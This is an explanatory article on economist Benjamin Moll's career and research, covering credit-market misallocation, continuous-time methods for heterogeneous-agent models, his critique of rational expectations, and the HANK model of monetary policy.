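# Benjamin Moll: his career in economics and his path to research on automation and inequality

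## Who is Benjamin Moll, and how did his career lead from Chicago to the LSE?

Benjamin Moll (born 1983) is a German macroeconomist and the Sir John Hicks Professor of Economics at the London School of Economics (LSE). He studies how differences in income and wealth affect the economy as a whole and the policies that governments and central banks can pursue. Economists know him best for his mathematical methods for solving models in which households differ, and for a 2018 paper with Greg Kaplan and Gianluca Violante on how interest rates affect household spending. In 2022 he published a theory of automation and inequality with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo. His later work grew out of his doctoral thesis on a different subject, the poverty of poor countries.

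A representative-agent model has one average household, which stands for all households. The economist works out how that household reacts to, say, a cut in interest rates, and assumes the whole country reacts the same way. A heterogeneous-agent model has many households or firms that differ in income, wealth or productivity. The economist must keep track of the distribution, meaning how many households there are at each level of income and wealth, and add up what they all do. A single household is much easier to handle, but de Guindos (2018), the vice-president of the European Central Bank, remarked in his speech *Benjamin Moll's contribution to macroeconomics* that it is clearly at odds with reality. A model with only one household also can't be used to study some questions, such as who gains from a policy and who loses.

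Moll does not regard heterogeneous-agent macroeconomics as a separate field. In the Mercatus Center interview *Ben Moll on the Basics of HANK Models*, he told the economist David Beckworth that economists can study the long run (growth) or the short run (recessions and recoveries), either with or without differences between people.

In the same interview, Moll gave his own history of macroeconomics. From the 1930s, when Keynes and others founded the field, until the 1970s, economists worked mostly with totals such as national output. Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti wrote about the division of income between workers and capitalists, but economists did very little work on how income differs from person to person. Moll calls the period from the 1970s to the 1990s the first generation of modern macroeconomics. Economists in this period derived the behaviour of the economy from the choices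 of households and firms, but their models nearly always had one representative household, so inequality could play no part.

In the second generation of models, from the 1990s to the financial crisis, Rao Aiyagari, Mark Huggett, Per Krusell, Tony Smith and others included unequal households, but typically found that inequality hardly mattered for the economy's totals. Krusell and Smith called this approximate aggregation. Rich households in the models behaved much like scaled-up poor ones, so who held the money made little difference to total spending. Moll stresses that the result was fragile. Inequality did matter in an extension later in Krusell and Smith's own paper, but the profession lost sight of it.

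Since the crisis a third generation has taken data on individual households more seriously. In those data, rich households behave differently from poor ones. They have a lower marginal propensity to consume, meaning they soon spend a smaller share of a small unexpected gain in income. Many households also can't borrow as much as they want. In models with these features, the distribution of income and wealth both affects the economy and is affected by it. Moll places much of his own work in this generation. He credits the change to better data, computers and algorithms, and to events, above all rising inequality and financial crises. He admits that his scheme simplifies a rich literature, and it also presents his own generation most favorably.

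### From microeconometrics to poor countries

Moll took one economics course at school in Germany. He liked the subject's questions, including why some countries are so much poorer than others, and he preferred shifting curves on a graph to memorising dates for history. He went to University College London partly to learn English. He told the Mercatus Center that the calculus in his first lecture shocked him, but it turned out to suit him. University College was very good at structural microeconometrics, which uses data on individual people or firms to estimate explicit models of how they behave. By the time he took his BSc in 2005, he was "100% sure" that he would specialise in that field.

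Moll gradually changed his mind at the University of Chicago. He enjoyed the first-year courses in macroeconomics, then specialised in labour, trade and development, and later returned to macroeconomics through development. He finished his doctorate in 2010. His CV lists his committee as Robert Townsend, Fernando Alvarez, Francisco Buera and Robert Lucas, the Nobel laureate who had done much to create the first generation of modern macroeconomics.

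In his thesis, Moll studied how much of the poverty of poor countries comes from their weak credit markets. He published its main part four years later as *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions* (Moll 2014). Suppose one entrepreneur has an excellent idea but no wealth, while another has a poor idea and plenty of wealth. The first has no collateral, so the bank will not lend enough. Moving a machine from the second entrepreneur to the first would raise the country's output, but nobody moves it. Economists call this misallocation of capital. It appears in national statistics as low total factor productivity (TFP), meaning that the country gets little output from its capital and labour.

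Productive entrepreneurs can, however, save instead of borrowing. High productivity brings high profits, and entrepreneurs who reinvest them for long enough will not need a loan. In Moll's analysis, whether saving can replace borrowing depends on how long their productivity stays high.

In the model every entrepreneur has some wealth and a productivity level z, which changes at random over time. With capital k and labour ℓ the entrepreneur produces

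y = (zk)^α ℓ^(1−α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Borrowing limits hold the entrepreneur's capital to at most λ times the entrepreneur's own wealth. If λ is 1 there is no credit at all, and a higher λ means better credit markets. Entrepreneurs above a certain productivity run firms and use all the capital they can get; those below it lend their wealth out. TFP then has a simple form. It is the average productivity of the entrepreneurs who run firms, weighted by their wealth and raised to the power α. So the country's productivity depends on whether the wealth is in the right hands.

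Two extreme cases show why it matters how long an entrepreneur's high productivity lasts. If productivity is fixed for life, the best entrepreneurs save at the highest rate, so their wealth grows fastest and in the very long run they own everything. Misallocation then disappears completely, however bad the banks are. If everyone instead draws a new productivity at every moment, today's best entrepreneurs were probably mediocre yesterday and had no chance to save. Wealth is then unrelated to talent, and the loss from misallocation is large and permanent.

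Real economies lie in between. Moll varies persistence, the correlation between an entrepreneur's productivity now and a year later, while keeping the inequality of productivity at any one time fixed. He proves that long-run TFP rises with persistence for a wide class of random processes.

The gains take time because saving is slow. This half of the argument rests on simulations, with λ set at 1.2 to match the amount of outside finance in India. If good fortune is fleeting, TFP jumps to its low long-run level, but if it lasts, wealth shifts towards productive people over many years. Even where TFP gets halfway to its new level in four to seven years, the capital stock takes 15 to 25. If wealth is poorly allocated at the start, the economy with lasting good fortune is less productive than the other for a while, although it ends up ahead. Comparing only the end points would miss this transition,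 which affects how long people in a poor country must wait to benefit from a reform.

The slow climb also helps explain Japan's post-war growth. Robert King and Sergio Rebelo had calculated that the standard growth model could explain this growth only with an interest rate of around 500 per cent in 1950. In Moll's model, when fortunes last, productivity keeps rising for years, and the interest rate rises in the early stages instead of starting extremely high.

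The size of the losses in practice is less certain. Moll puts the realistic range of the yearly correlation at about 0.75 to 0.97, where long-run TFP is most sensitive to it, so two reasonable estimates can imply very different losses. He concludes that credit markets can matter in both the short run and the long run. VoxChina's *When Do Financial Frictions Matter for Misallocation?* gives a simpler reading, counting the paper among those that find only modest losses. It contrasts the paper with a model based on Chinese firms, in which better finance brings large gains when other things also distort where capital goes. The two results need not conflict, since Moll's long-run theorem considers the credit problem by itself. He also leaves out fixed costs. An entrepreneur who is far from affording a factory may never start saving for one, and to the extent that such cases are common, Moll regards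 his estimates as a lower bound.

This model treats time as continuous, and one differential equation tracks how much of the country's wealth each productivity type holds. In a footnote, Moll thanks Jean-Michel Lasry, a French mathematician who became a regular co-author, for teaching him the technique used in one of the proofs.

Moll then looked for other reasons why productivity is low in poor countries. In *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, Lucas and Moll (2014) model an economy in which people divide their time between producing and meeting others, and adopt the method of anyone they meet who is more productive. People in the model spend too little time learning because they ignore the benefit to those who will later learn from them. In *Life Cycle Wage Growth across Countries*, Lagakos, Moll and colleagues (2018) compared household surveys from 18 countries and found that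 wages almost double over a working life in rich countries but rise by only about half in poor ones. Either workers in poor countries learn less on the job or they find it harder to move to a better job. The surveys, which include no country in sub-Saharan Africa, cannot fully separate the two explanations.

### Princeton and London

Moll went to Princeton as a research scholar in 2010 and became an assistant professor there in 2011. He received tenure in 2017 and a full professorship in 2018. At Princeton, he and his colleague Kaplan began to discuss how policies meant to stabilize the economy would work if households differed. Those conversations led Moll to study recessions and monetary policy. By October 2017, he had two research agendas, which he described in *Research Statement* (Moll, 2017). One was still why some countries are so much poorer than others, and the other was how inequality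 within a country affects its economy. The two were closely related, because in his thesis he had already treated a country's output as depending on who owns its wealth.

Moll's first major honour for this work was the Bernácer Prize, which sources date to either 2017 or 2018. The prize goes each year to a European economist under 40 who works on macroeconomics or finance. Its website lists Moll as the 2017 winner, for bringing differences between consumers and between firms into macroeconomic models, and a Princeton notice, *Moll Receives 2017 Bernácer Prize* (Kelly, 2018), gives the same year. But de Guindos called it the 2018 prize at the ceremony in Madrid on 23 November 2018, and Moll's CV also lists it under 2018.

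He spent that autumn as a visiting professor at the LSE and joined it as a professor in 2019, although his CV lists his Princeton professorship as lasting until 2020. In 2019 he also won a Philip Leverhulme Prize, which rewards researchers with an international reputation whose best work may be still to come. He planned to spend part of the prize money on trips to Norway, where official records cover people's wealth in unusual detail. In LSE's interview about the award, *2019 Philip Leverhulme Prize*, he said he was trying to find out how far automation had caused the unequal growth of rich countries.

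His most visible policy work was on a largely unrelated question, whether Germany should stop buying Russian energy. Germans began to debate this when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia had supplied 55 per cent of Germany's gas the year before, according to Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*. On 7 March nine economists, including Moll, published a policy brief on what a complete stop would cost, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022). They estimated that GDP would fall by between 0.5 and 3 per cent in the short run, compared with 4.5 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020, reasoning that firms and households would find substitutes for part of the missing energy. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, thought it "honestly irresponsible to calculate around with some mathematical models", as translated in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Substitutes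 Are Everywhere* (2023). The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy. Russia itself cut off the gas in the summer of 2022. The next year, Moll and colleagues described how firms and households had adapted and argued that Germany could have withstood a stop as early as April 2022, as ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023) reports. They were judging their own forecast, but Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, also found that events had borne it out. Hassan cautioned that such a forecast assumes good policy, because people must still face prices that give them a reason to use less gas. GDP is also a narrow test. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

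Moll has held the Sir John Hicks chair since 2024. That year he also became a co-editor of the *American Economic Review*, which had published his thesis paper and his paper with Kaplan and Violante. In 2025 he received a European Research Council Advanced Grant, which funds ambitious long-term projects by established researchers. He lists the Cowles Lecture, an invited lecture at the Econometric Society's meetings, for 2026. In July 2026 LSE (2026) announced his election to the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences.

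Moll won the 2024 Calvó-Armengol International Prize, whose jury gave fuller reasons than those for any of his other awards. The Barcelona School of Economics and the government of Andorra give the prize every two years to a social scientist aged 40 or under, for work on social structure and what it means for the economy. The jurors named the thesis paper, the work on inequality and automation, and the paper on monetary policy. In the Barcelona School of Economics' *Jury Statement on the Selection of Benjamin Moll*, they also praised the thesis on technical grounds. Economists had avoided models with many different people largely because they were so hard to solve, and Moll had shown that one such model could be fairly simple.

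## How did he make models of unequal households easier to solve?

In a model of unequal households, how much each household saves depends on the interest rate, and the interest rate depends on how much all households save together. With one average household, economists can sometimes avoid this circularity by asking what a benevolent planner would choose, since a planner needs no prices. With many different households, they usually have to find the interest rate, each household's saving and the distribution of wealth all at once.

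The standard model of this kind goes back to Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and Rao Aiyagari. In Huggett's version, incomes jump at random between a low and a high level, as if people kept losing and finding jobs. People cannot insure against low income, so they save in bonds when income is high, and when it is low they draw on their savings or borrow, up to a limit. The supply of bonds is fixed, so the interest rate adjusts until people want to hold exactly that amount. Economists had mostly solved such models in discrete time, where time moves in steps of a quarter or a year. The computations were often slow, and economists could prove little about the results.

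Moll and four co-authors recast the model in continuous time in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics* (Achdou, Han and colleagues, 2022). Two of the co-authors, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, had founded the theory of mean field games, the mathematics of games with very many small players. In a game with a few players, each must consider how the others will react, but when there are so many that no single one matters, each needs to respond only to the distribution of all the others. The name comes from physics, where researchers can approximate a large system of particles by letting each particle interact only with the average of the rest.

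Moll had already used equations of this type in his thesis. But he and his co-authors could not simply apply mathematicians' existing theorems, which did not cover several ordinary features of economic models. In a separate article, *Partial differential equation models in macroeconomics* (Achdou, Buera and colleagues), he and others tried to interest mathematicians in this gap and listed open problems.

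### The two equations

Let a be a household's wealth, which is negative if the household is in debt. Let j be its income state, 1 for low and 2 for high, and let k be the other state. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation gives the best saving choice:

ρ v_j(a) = max over c of { u(c) + v_j′(a) · (y_j + r a − c) } + λ_j · (v_k(a) − v_j(a))

Here c is consumption per year and u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, it brings. The value v_j(a) is the total utility the household can expect from now on, with later utility discounted at the rate ρ. The household earns y_j, and r is the interest rate, so y_j + r a − c is the wealth it adds in a year. The slope v_j′(a) is the value to the household of one more unit of wealth. Households leave income state j at the rate λ_j, so the last term is the expected gain or loss from a change of income.

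The household should consume until a little more consumption is worth as much as a little more wealth, which means u′(c) = v_j′(a). This condition gives its consumption, c_j(a), and its saving, s_j(a) = y_j + r a − c_j(a).

The Kolmogorov forward (KF) equation turns these choices into a distribution of wealth:

0 = − d/da [ s_j(a) g_j(a) ] − λ_j g_j(a) + λ_k g_k(a)

The density g_j(a) measures how many households have income y_j and wealth close to a. The first term is the number of households that reach this wealth by saving or drawing down savings, minus the number that leave it in the same ways. The second subtracts households whose income changes from y_j, and the third adds those whose income changes to y_j. The terms sum to zero, so the distribution stays the same while individual households move within it.

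If the economy is still adjusting, say after a reform, both equations gain a term for time. The computer solves the HJB equation backward from the future, because today's saving depends on what people expect later, and solves the KF equation forward from today's distribution.

The borrowing limit appears in neither equation. Wealth moves continuously, so a household even slightly above the limit will still be above it an instant later, and the limit does not restrict its choice at that moment. Achdou and colleagues therefore need only one extra condition, which stops households at the limit from borrowing more. In discrete time, a household some way above the limit may hit it in the next period, and the programmer has to check for this case by case.

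### From a guess to an answer

The computer cannot handle every possible level of wealth, so it works on a grid of, say, 1,000 levels for each income. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Guess an interest rate.
2. Solve the HJB equation on the grid, which gives saving at every point.
3. Solve the KF equation for the distribution of wealth that this saving produces.
4. Add up everyone's bonds. If people want to hold more than the supply, lower the interest rate; if they want less, raise it. Then go back to step 2.

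Here is an example of steps 2 and 3 at one grid point. Suppose marginal utility is 1/c², where c is consumption, and one more unit of wealth is worth 0.25 to a low-income household at this point. Then 1/c² = 0.25, so the household consumes 2. If its income, including interest, is 1.5, its wealth falls by 0.5 a year.

The 0.25 is a slope, which the computer estimates from the difference in value between this grid point and a neighbour. It uses the point below because this household is getting poorer, and would use the point above if the household were getting richer. Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1991 that grid methods for HJB equations converge to the true solution if they meet three conditions. Choosing the neighbour in the direction the household's wealth is moving allows the method to meet the hardest of the three.

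If grid points are 0.1 apart, a household losing 0.5 a year moves to the point below at a rate of 5 times a year. The computer writes this rate into a large matrix A, which has one row and one column for each combination of wealth and income. The row for this grid point has a 5 in the column for the point below, λ₁ in the column for the same wealth with high income, and −(5 + λ₁) in its own column. The HJB equation then becomes ρv = u + Av, where v and u list the values and utilities at all grid points.

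Each row of A shows where households at one point are going, and each column shows where the households at one point are coming from. The KF equation requires the information in the columns, so the computer swaps rows and columns to get the transpose Aᵀ, then solves 0 = Aᵀg for the distribution g. After step 2, step 3 takes only a few more lines of code.

The matrix is also almost entirely zeros, because wealth can move only to a neighbouring point. With 1,000 wealth levels and two incomes, it has four million entries, of which at most 6,000 differ from zero, and standard software solves such systems very quickly. Consumption is also easier to compute in continuous time. In the example, c follows from the slope by simple algebra. In discrete time, today's choice depends on the slope at tomorrow's wealth, which itself depends on today's choice, so the computer usually has to search for the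 answer at every point.

Parts of this method don't require continuous time. The loop over interest rates is nearly the same as in older methods, and Achdou and colleagues note that economists could use the transpose in discrete time too, though many simulate large numbers of households instead. But their method handles some problems that are difficult to solve with the older ones, such as modeling houses that people can only buy whole and with a down payment. Moll posts the code on his website in several programming languages.

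Other researchers have adopted the method. Camilli, Tang and Zhou (2025), in *A semi-Lagrangian method for solving state constraint Mean Field Games in Macroeconomics*, describe it as widely applied to wealth distribution, income inequality and fiscal policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) has a chapter on the same two equations. Moll used the method for the two-asset household model in his work on monetary policy.

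### How poor households run out of money

Continuous time also made it possible to prove things that economists had known only from computations. One result describes low-income households close to the borrowing limit, which we can write a_min. If the interest rate is below ρ and the limit is stricter than what households could ever repay, their saving is approximately

s₁(a) ≈ −√( 2ν · (a − a_min) ),

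where ν is a constant that measures how fast they approach the limit. A household that starts with wealth a₀ and stays on the low income hits the limit after about √(2(a₀ − a_min)/ν) years. Four times as much wealth lasts only twice as long, because the richer household also spends faster. Since households reach the limit in finite time, a visible share of the population sits exactly on it. The formula also implies that poorer households have a higher marginal propensity to consume (MPC).

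The constant has a simple formula, ν ≈ (ρ − r)·σ·c₁ + λ₁(c₂ − c₁), where c₁ and c₂ are consumption at the limit on the low and high income and σ is people's willingness to shift consumption over time. The formula explains why, in simulations, more generous unemployment benefits raise the MPC of the unemployed when benefits are low but lower it when they are already high. The increase looks odd because one would expect better insurance to lower the MPC. It happens because hitting the limit becomes less painful, so people take less care to avoid it.

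Achdou and colleagues also prove that the model has only one long-run equilibrium if σ is at least 1 and nobody can borrow. If it had several, two otherwise identical countries might end up with different interest rates and distributions of wealth because they started differently. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, although another economist has found a related model with several equilibria when σ is about 0.15. Wealth in the basic model has a finite maximum, so the model cannot reproduce very large fortunes unless one adds a risky asset.

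### When a shock hits everyone

The models so far include only personal risk. One household loses a job while another finds one, and the economy's totals stay constant or follow a path that everyone knows. Recessions and financial crises hit the whole economy at unpredictable times, so households can't know future interest rates and wages and have to forecast them.

Under rational expectations, people forecast as well as the model allows. Wages and interest rates depend on how much everyone works and saves, and so on the whole distribution of wealth. A household therefore cannot properly forecast next year's interest rate without forecasting next year's distribution, which requires knowing how every other type of household will behave. Today's prices are not enough, because two economies can have the same interest rate today and different ones next year if more of the wealth in one belongs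 to people who are about to spend it.

The value of a household then depends on its own wealth and income, the state of the economy and the entire distribution. Mathematicians call the equation for this value the Master equation, and some have nicknamed it the "Monster equation". A computer might store the distribution as a list of 100,000 numbers, and a grid with only ten points for each number would have 10 to the power of 100,000 points.

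Most economists get around this by approximation. In *Using the Sequence-Space Jacobian to Solve and Estimate Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, Auclert, Bardóczy and colleagues (2021) work with paths over time, such as the interest rate in each future quarter. They start from an economy at rest and calculate how a small change in the rate at one date would alter total saving at every date. They collect these responses in a matrix, the Jacobian, and use it to solve for the path on which markets clear after a shock. For small shocks, only the expected path of prices matters, so households in the calculation don't need to consider every distribution that might arise. The method is fast enough to fit large models to data.

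Moll has also worked in this tradition. With SeHyoun Ahn, Kaplan and others, he extended the continuous-time method to economy-wide shocks, using a similar small-shock approximation. For readers who needed to solve such models, Moll (2020) recommended a technique that builds on the sequence-space approach.

He has since become more critical. In an essay he revised in 2025, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024), he argues that economists should drop rational expectations about prices from these models. He imagines living in one of them and deciding whether to take out a mortgage, which would require him to forecast interest rates by forecasting who will own what across the United States, or perhaps the world. Real people don't do this. If the problem is hard to solve even with the best computers, he argues, it makes little sense to assume that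 households solve it.

The same assumption causes the computational trouble. Once we know what households do, it is easy to calculate how the distribution changes from one year to the next. The problem becomes enormous only when the distribution enters households' forecasts. Moll finds this ironic, since Lucas, who sat on his thesis committee, and others adopted rational expectations in the 1970s partly because it gave them models that they could compute and fit to data. It still does when a model has one average household, but it makes models with unequal households harder to compute.

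Small-shock approximations avoid this problem, but Moll objects that they cannot explain crises. An economy prone to crises is like a ball that can rest in either of two hollows. Random knocks usually leave it near the bottom of one, but occasionally a series of them throws it into the other, where it stays for some time. An approximation around the first hollow leaves out the second. Krusell and Smith's older method, in which households forecast a few summary figures such as average wealth, can handle large shocks. Moll still thinks it is unrealistic, because he knows of no evidence that people forecast average wealth in order to forecast interest rates. He is more favourable to a version in which the summary figures are the prices themselves.

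What should replace rational expectations? "I only know the problem, not the solution!" he writes in a footnote, but he sets three criteria:

- **The model must become easier to compute.** This excludes several popular theories of biased beliefs, at least in their standard form, because they start from the rational forecast and then distort it. Someone still has to work out the rational forecast.
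- **Beliefs must fit the evidence.** Surveys show that people disagree widely about the future, whereas under rational expectations they all hold the same view.
- **Beliefs must respond to what happens in the model.** In familiar conditions they should be roughly right, and they should change when policy changes. Otherwise the model is open to Lucas's famous objection that people do not go on behaving in the old way under a new policy.

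### Learning from prices

In December 2025 Moll, Yucheng Yang, Chiyuan Wang and Andreas Schaab proposed a method in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a program improves its decisions by trying them out in simulations. It doesn't need a formula for the odds it faces, just as a person can estimate the average roll of a loaded die by rolling it many times.

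The households in this method ignore the distribution of wealth. A table lists how much they consume for each combination of own wealth, own income, the state of the economy and current prices. The computer starts with a rough guess at the table and simulates many possible histories of the economy, 512 in the main experiments. In each period it adds up what households would save at each possible interest rate and finds the rate at which the bond market clears. It then moves the distribution forward one period with a transposed matrix, much as in the 2022 paper. After simulating the histories, it calculates average lifetime utility, works out which changes to the table would raise it, adjusts the table slightly in that direction and repeats the process. The table converges after about 400 to 500 rounds.

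"Structural" in the title refers to what households already know, which is their own budget and the odds of their income changing. The program therefore has to learn only about prices and economy-wide shocks from the simulations. It also treats prices as given when it improves the table. Otherwise, the households would in effect learn to act as a cartel and push the interest rate in their favour.

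On a single graphics processor, Yang and colleagues solve Krusell and Smith's model in about 57 seconds, Huggett's model with economy-wide shocks in 75 seconds, and a model with slowly adjusting prices in 200 seconds. The time for Krusell and Smith's model is similar to that of other methods that allow for large shocks. The Huggett result is more impressive because when the organisers of a project that led to a 2010 journal issue asked several teams to solve that model, none succeeded, and the organisers dropped it.

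The evidence on accuracy is good, but it is strongest for the easier cases. When interest rates follow a fixed random process, the new method gives almost the same consumption as standard methods, which are trusted in that case. In Krusell and Smith's model, Yang and colleagues compared it with *DeepHAM* (2021), which uses neural networks to solve the problem with the distribution included. Given the same shocks, the two produced nearly identical paths of consumption and capital. But Krusell and Smith had found that inequality hardly affects the totals in this model, so ignoring the distribution should do little harm there. Yang and colleagues had no such benchmark for the Huggett model with shocks. Instead, they let households also remember the previous period's interest rate, and behaviour barely changed. This is reassuring, but the test added only one period of memory.

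Reinforcement learning has a mixed record elsewhere. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that such programs are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor solution without any sign of a problem. Where economists can still compute the exact answer, older methods usually do as well or better. Yang and colleagues reduce these risks by using a simple table and exact knowledge of each household's situation, but their method still needs a sensible first guess, in which people save more when the interest rate rises. Their results also vary more from run to run for very rich households, which seldom appear in the simulations.

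The authors say the method meets Moll's criteria for computation and for beliefs that respond to the model, but not his criterion for evidence. They present it as a computational method and do not claim that people learn this way. All the households still share one table, and so one view of the future, which the surveys contradict.

Defenders of rational expectations can fairly reply that the assumption leaves the economist no freedom to choose beliefs that produce a desired result, and Moll accepts that any replacement needs comparable discipline. They can also point to the comparison with *DeepHAM*. If households that look only at prices behave almost exactly like households with rational expectations, the assumption may describe behaviour well even though nobody makes the calculation. For ordinary recessions the sequence-space approach is fast and well tested, and Auclert and colleagues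 can also trace the full effects of one large shock, provided no further surprises follow. That condition matters in a crisis, because people who fear another shock save more and lend less before it arrives. The case for the new method is therefore strongest for financial crises, which Yang and colleagues name as a particularly promising use but have not yet modelled.

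## What did he, Kaplan and Violante find about monetary policy?

Moll's conversations with Greg Kaplan at Princeton grew into a joint project with Gianluca Violante. Kaplan and Violante had published a model in 2014 in which households save in two kinds of asset, only one of which is easy to draw on. The three economists put such households into a standard model of monetary policy. They released the result as a working paper, *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, in 2016 and published the final version under the same title in 2018.

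HANK stands for Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian. In New Keynesian models, firms adjust their prices slowly, so when a central bank cuts its interest rate, the real rate (the rate after inflation) also falls. This changes how much people buy and how much firms produce. The older version, with one average household, is called RANK, for Representative Agent New Keynesian.

### A rate cut with one average household

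In RANK a rate cut works mainly by changing when the household spends. Saving pays less, so the household spends sooner. Its consumption C follows the rule

growth rate of C = σ · (r − ρ),

where r is the real interest rate, and ρ and σ are again the household's discount rate and its willingness to shift consumption over time. Normally r equals ρ and consumption is constant. After a cut, r is below ρ for a while, so consumption falls during that time. Since it ends at its normal level, it has to start above it, which means that the household spends more as soon as the rate drops.

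Kaplan, Moll and Violante divide the effects of an interest rate cut into two parts. Direct effects are households' responses to the lower rate itself, with their wages, taxes and government payments held fixed. Indirect effects are their responses to the changes that follow. Firms sell more, so they hire more and pay more in wages, and workers spend part of the extra pay.

If the cut fades at a rate of η per quarter, the direct share in the simplest RANK model is η/(ρ + η). With the realistic values η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.005, that is 99 per cent. The indirect share is tiny because the household's marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is only ρ, or about half a cent per quarter out of an extra dollar. The household can borrow and save freely, so it spreads any gain over its whole future. Kaplan, Moll and Violante also got 99 per cent from a much more detailed RANK model by Frank Smets and Rafael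 Wouters.

Real households behave differently. Americans spent roughly 15 to 25 per cent of their 2001 tax rebates and 2008 stimulus payments within three months. Between a quarter and a third of households have almost no money they can easily access. In national data, consumption responds only weakly to interest rates once economists allow for changes in income.

An example with invented numbers shows why the MPC matters so much. Suppose a rate cut directly adds 0.2 to spending, which becomes other people's income. If households spend 30 per cent of extra income, they spend another 0.06, which also becomes income, and so on. Spending rises by 0.2/(1 − 0.3) in total, or about 0.29, and less than a third of that is indirect. If households spend 60 per cent of extra income, the total rise is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, of which 0.3 is indirect.

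This is the Keynesian multiplier that first-year students learn. In his interview with the Mercatus Center, Moll said RANK is "not very Keynesian at all" because its multiplier is so small.

The toy example leaves out that people who live from one pay packet to the next hardly respond to interest rates, so the direct effect shrinks when there are more of them. In a simple model where a share Λ of households spend all their income, the direct effect is multiplied by 1 − Λ and the multiplier rises to 1/(1 − Λ). These changes cancel out, so a higher MPC changes how monetary policy works but need not make it stronger.

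### Wealthy households with no cash

In HANK each household has a liquid account, which it can use at any time, and an illiquid one, which pays a higher return but charges a fee for deposits and withdrawals. Income risk works as in Huggett's model, so households that have been unlucky for some time run out of liquid savings. Others, such as a family with a valuable house and an empty bank account, are quite rich but keep nearly everything in the illiquid account because of its higher return. Kaplan and colleagues call the first group the poor hand-to-mouth and the second the wealthy hand-to-mouth, since both spend most of what comes in. Households move in and out of these groups over time.

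Kaplan, Moll and Violante kept the rest of the model conventional. Firms adjust prices slowly, and the central bank follows a Taylor rule, raising its interest rate by more than any rise in inflation.

To match the model to American data from 2004, Moll, Kaplan and Violante counted bank deposits and bonds, minus credit card debt, as liquid assets, which came to 26 per cent of a year's GDP. They counted houses, durable goods and shares, minus the loans on them, as illiquid assets, which came to 292 per cent. Shares count as illiquid because nearly three-quarters of them are in retirement accounts or private businesses. The liquid account pays 2 per cent a year after inflation and the illiquid one 5.7 per cent. They estimated income risk from Social Security records of men's earnings, and found that a large temporary shock arrives about every three years and a lasting change in a person's career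 about every 38 years.

They then chose the fees, the cost of borrowing and the households' patience so that the model matched the data on the amounts of wealth and the share of households without cash. In the data, 10 per cent of households are poor hand-to-mouth and 20 per cent are wealthy hand-to-mouth. In the model, the shares are 10 and 19 per cent.

The average household in the model spends 16 per cent of an unexpected $500 within a quarter, which is at the lower end of the estimates from the rebates. Hand-to-mouth households spend a lot of it, while others spend very little. Kaplan and colleagues did not set the model to produce the 16 per cent figure, so it is some evidence in the model's favour, although they chose their targets partly because these strongly affect the share that households spend. The model understates how much liquid wealth the very rich hold, with the top 1 per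 cent of holders owning 18 per cent of it in the model and 47 per cent in the data.

### Mostly through wages

The main experiment is a surprise interest rate cut of one percentage point (annualized), which fades over about six quarters. The table compares HANK with versions of RANK and of a two-agent model (TANK) that also include capital and government debt. In TANK, 30 per cent of households always spend all their income and the rest save as in RANK. The response is the percentage rise in consumption divided by the fall in the interest rate.

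| Model | Response of consumption | Direct share |
|---|---|---|
| RANK | 2.07 | 94% |
| TANK | 2.77 | 50% |
| HANK | 2.93 | 19% |

In HANK, 51 per cent of the response comes from higher wages and 32 per cent from larger government payments. Households with no liquid wealth account for about a fifth of all consumption and respond about three times as strongly as other households.

The direct effect is also small among people who do have some money, though the reasons are less obvious. Most have less than $20,000 in liquid savings and know they may run out after a bad year, so they plan less far ahead than the household in RANK. They also earn less interest on their savings after the cut. And some respond by moving money into the illiquid account, where it still earns a good return, instead of spending it.

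The direct share stays small, near 20 per cent, when Kaplan and colleagues change the borrowing limit, the fees or how slowly prices adjust. The size of the total response is much less certain, because it depends on which account the economist assigns profits to. In New Keynesian models, profits fall when the economy expands because wages rise faster than prices. When all profits go into the illiquid account, the total response is 2.06. When only a tenth do, it is 6.50, although investment then reacts far more than it does in reality.

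### Who gets the government's savings?

A rate cut also saves the government money by reducing the interest it pays on its debt. In RANK, when or how the government passes on these savings makes no difference. The average household owns the government's bonds, so it loses in interest exactly what it will gain in lower taxes, and it can borrow or save until the tax cut comes. This result, called Ricardian equivalence, fails in HANK because a hand-to-mouth household spends a payment when it arrives and cannot spend it earlier.

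In the main experiment the government immediately pays out its savings, and the extra tax revenue from higher wages, in equal amounts to all households. If it buys goods and services instead, consumption rises by about as much, but the response of output nearly doubles, from 3.96 to 7.74. If it mostly reduces its debt and pays households later, the response of consumption is only 1.68, less than in RANK, and the direct share rises to 42 per cent. The paper's best-known figure, that about 80 per cent of the effect is indirect, thus depends partly on the assumption that the government pays out the money immediately. Even the lower figure of about 60 per cent is far above anything in RANK. Kaplan and colleagues knew of no evidence on how governments are most likely to respond.

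The timing of a rate cut matters for the same reason. In RANK, a large, brief cut has the same effect as a small, lasting one if the two add up to the same amount. In HANK, the brief cut has a larger effect because the government saves more on interest at once and can pay out the savings sooner.

Two years later, Moll, Kaplan and Violante, with Felipe Alves of the Bank of Canada, compared several such assumptions in *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK* (2020). They started from a version in which government debt absorbs the savings at first. When the government instead paid them out immediately, consumption in the first quarter rose by 2.1 times as much. No other assumption mattered nearly as much. Changing which account profits go into moved the response by between −10 and +20 per cent.

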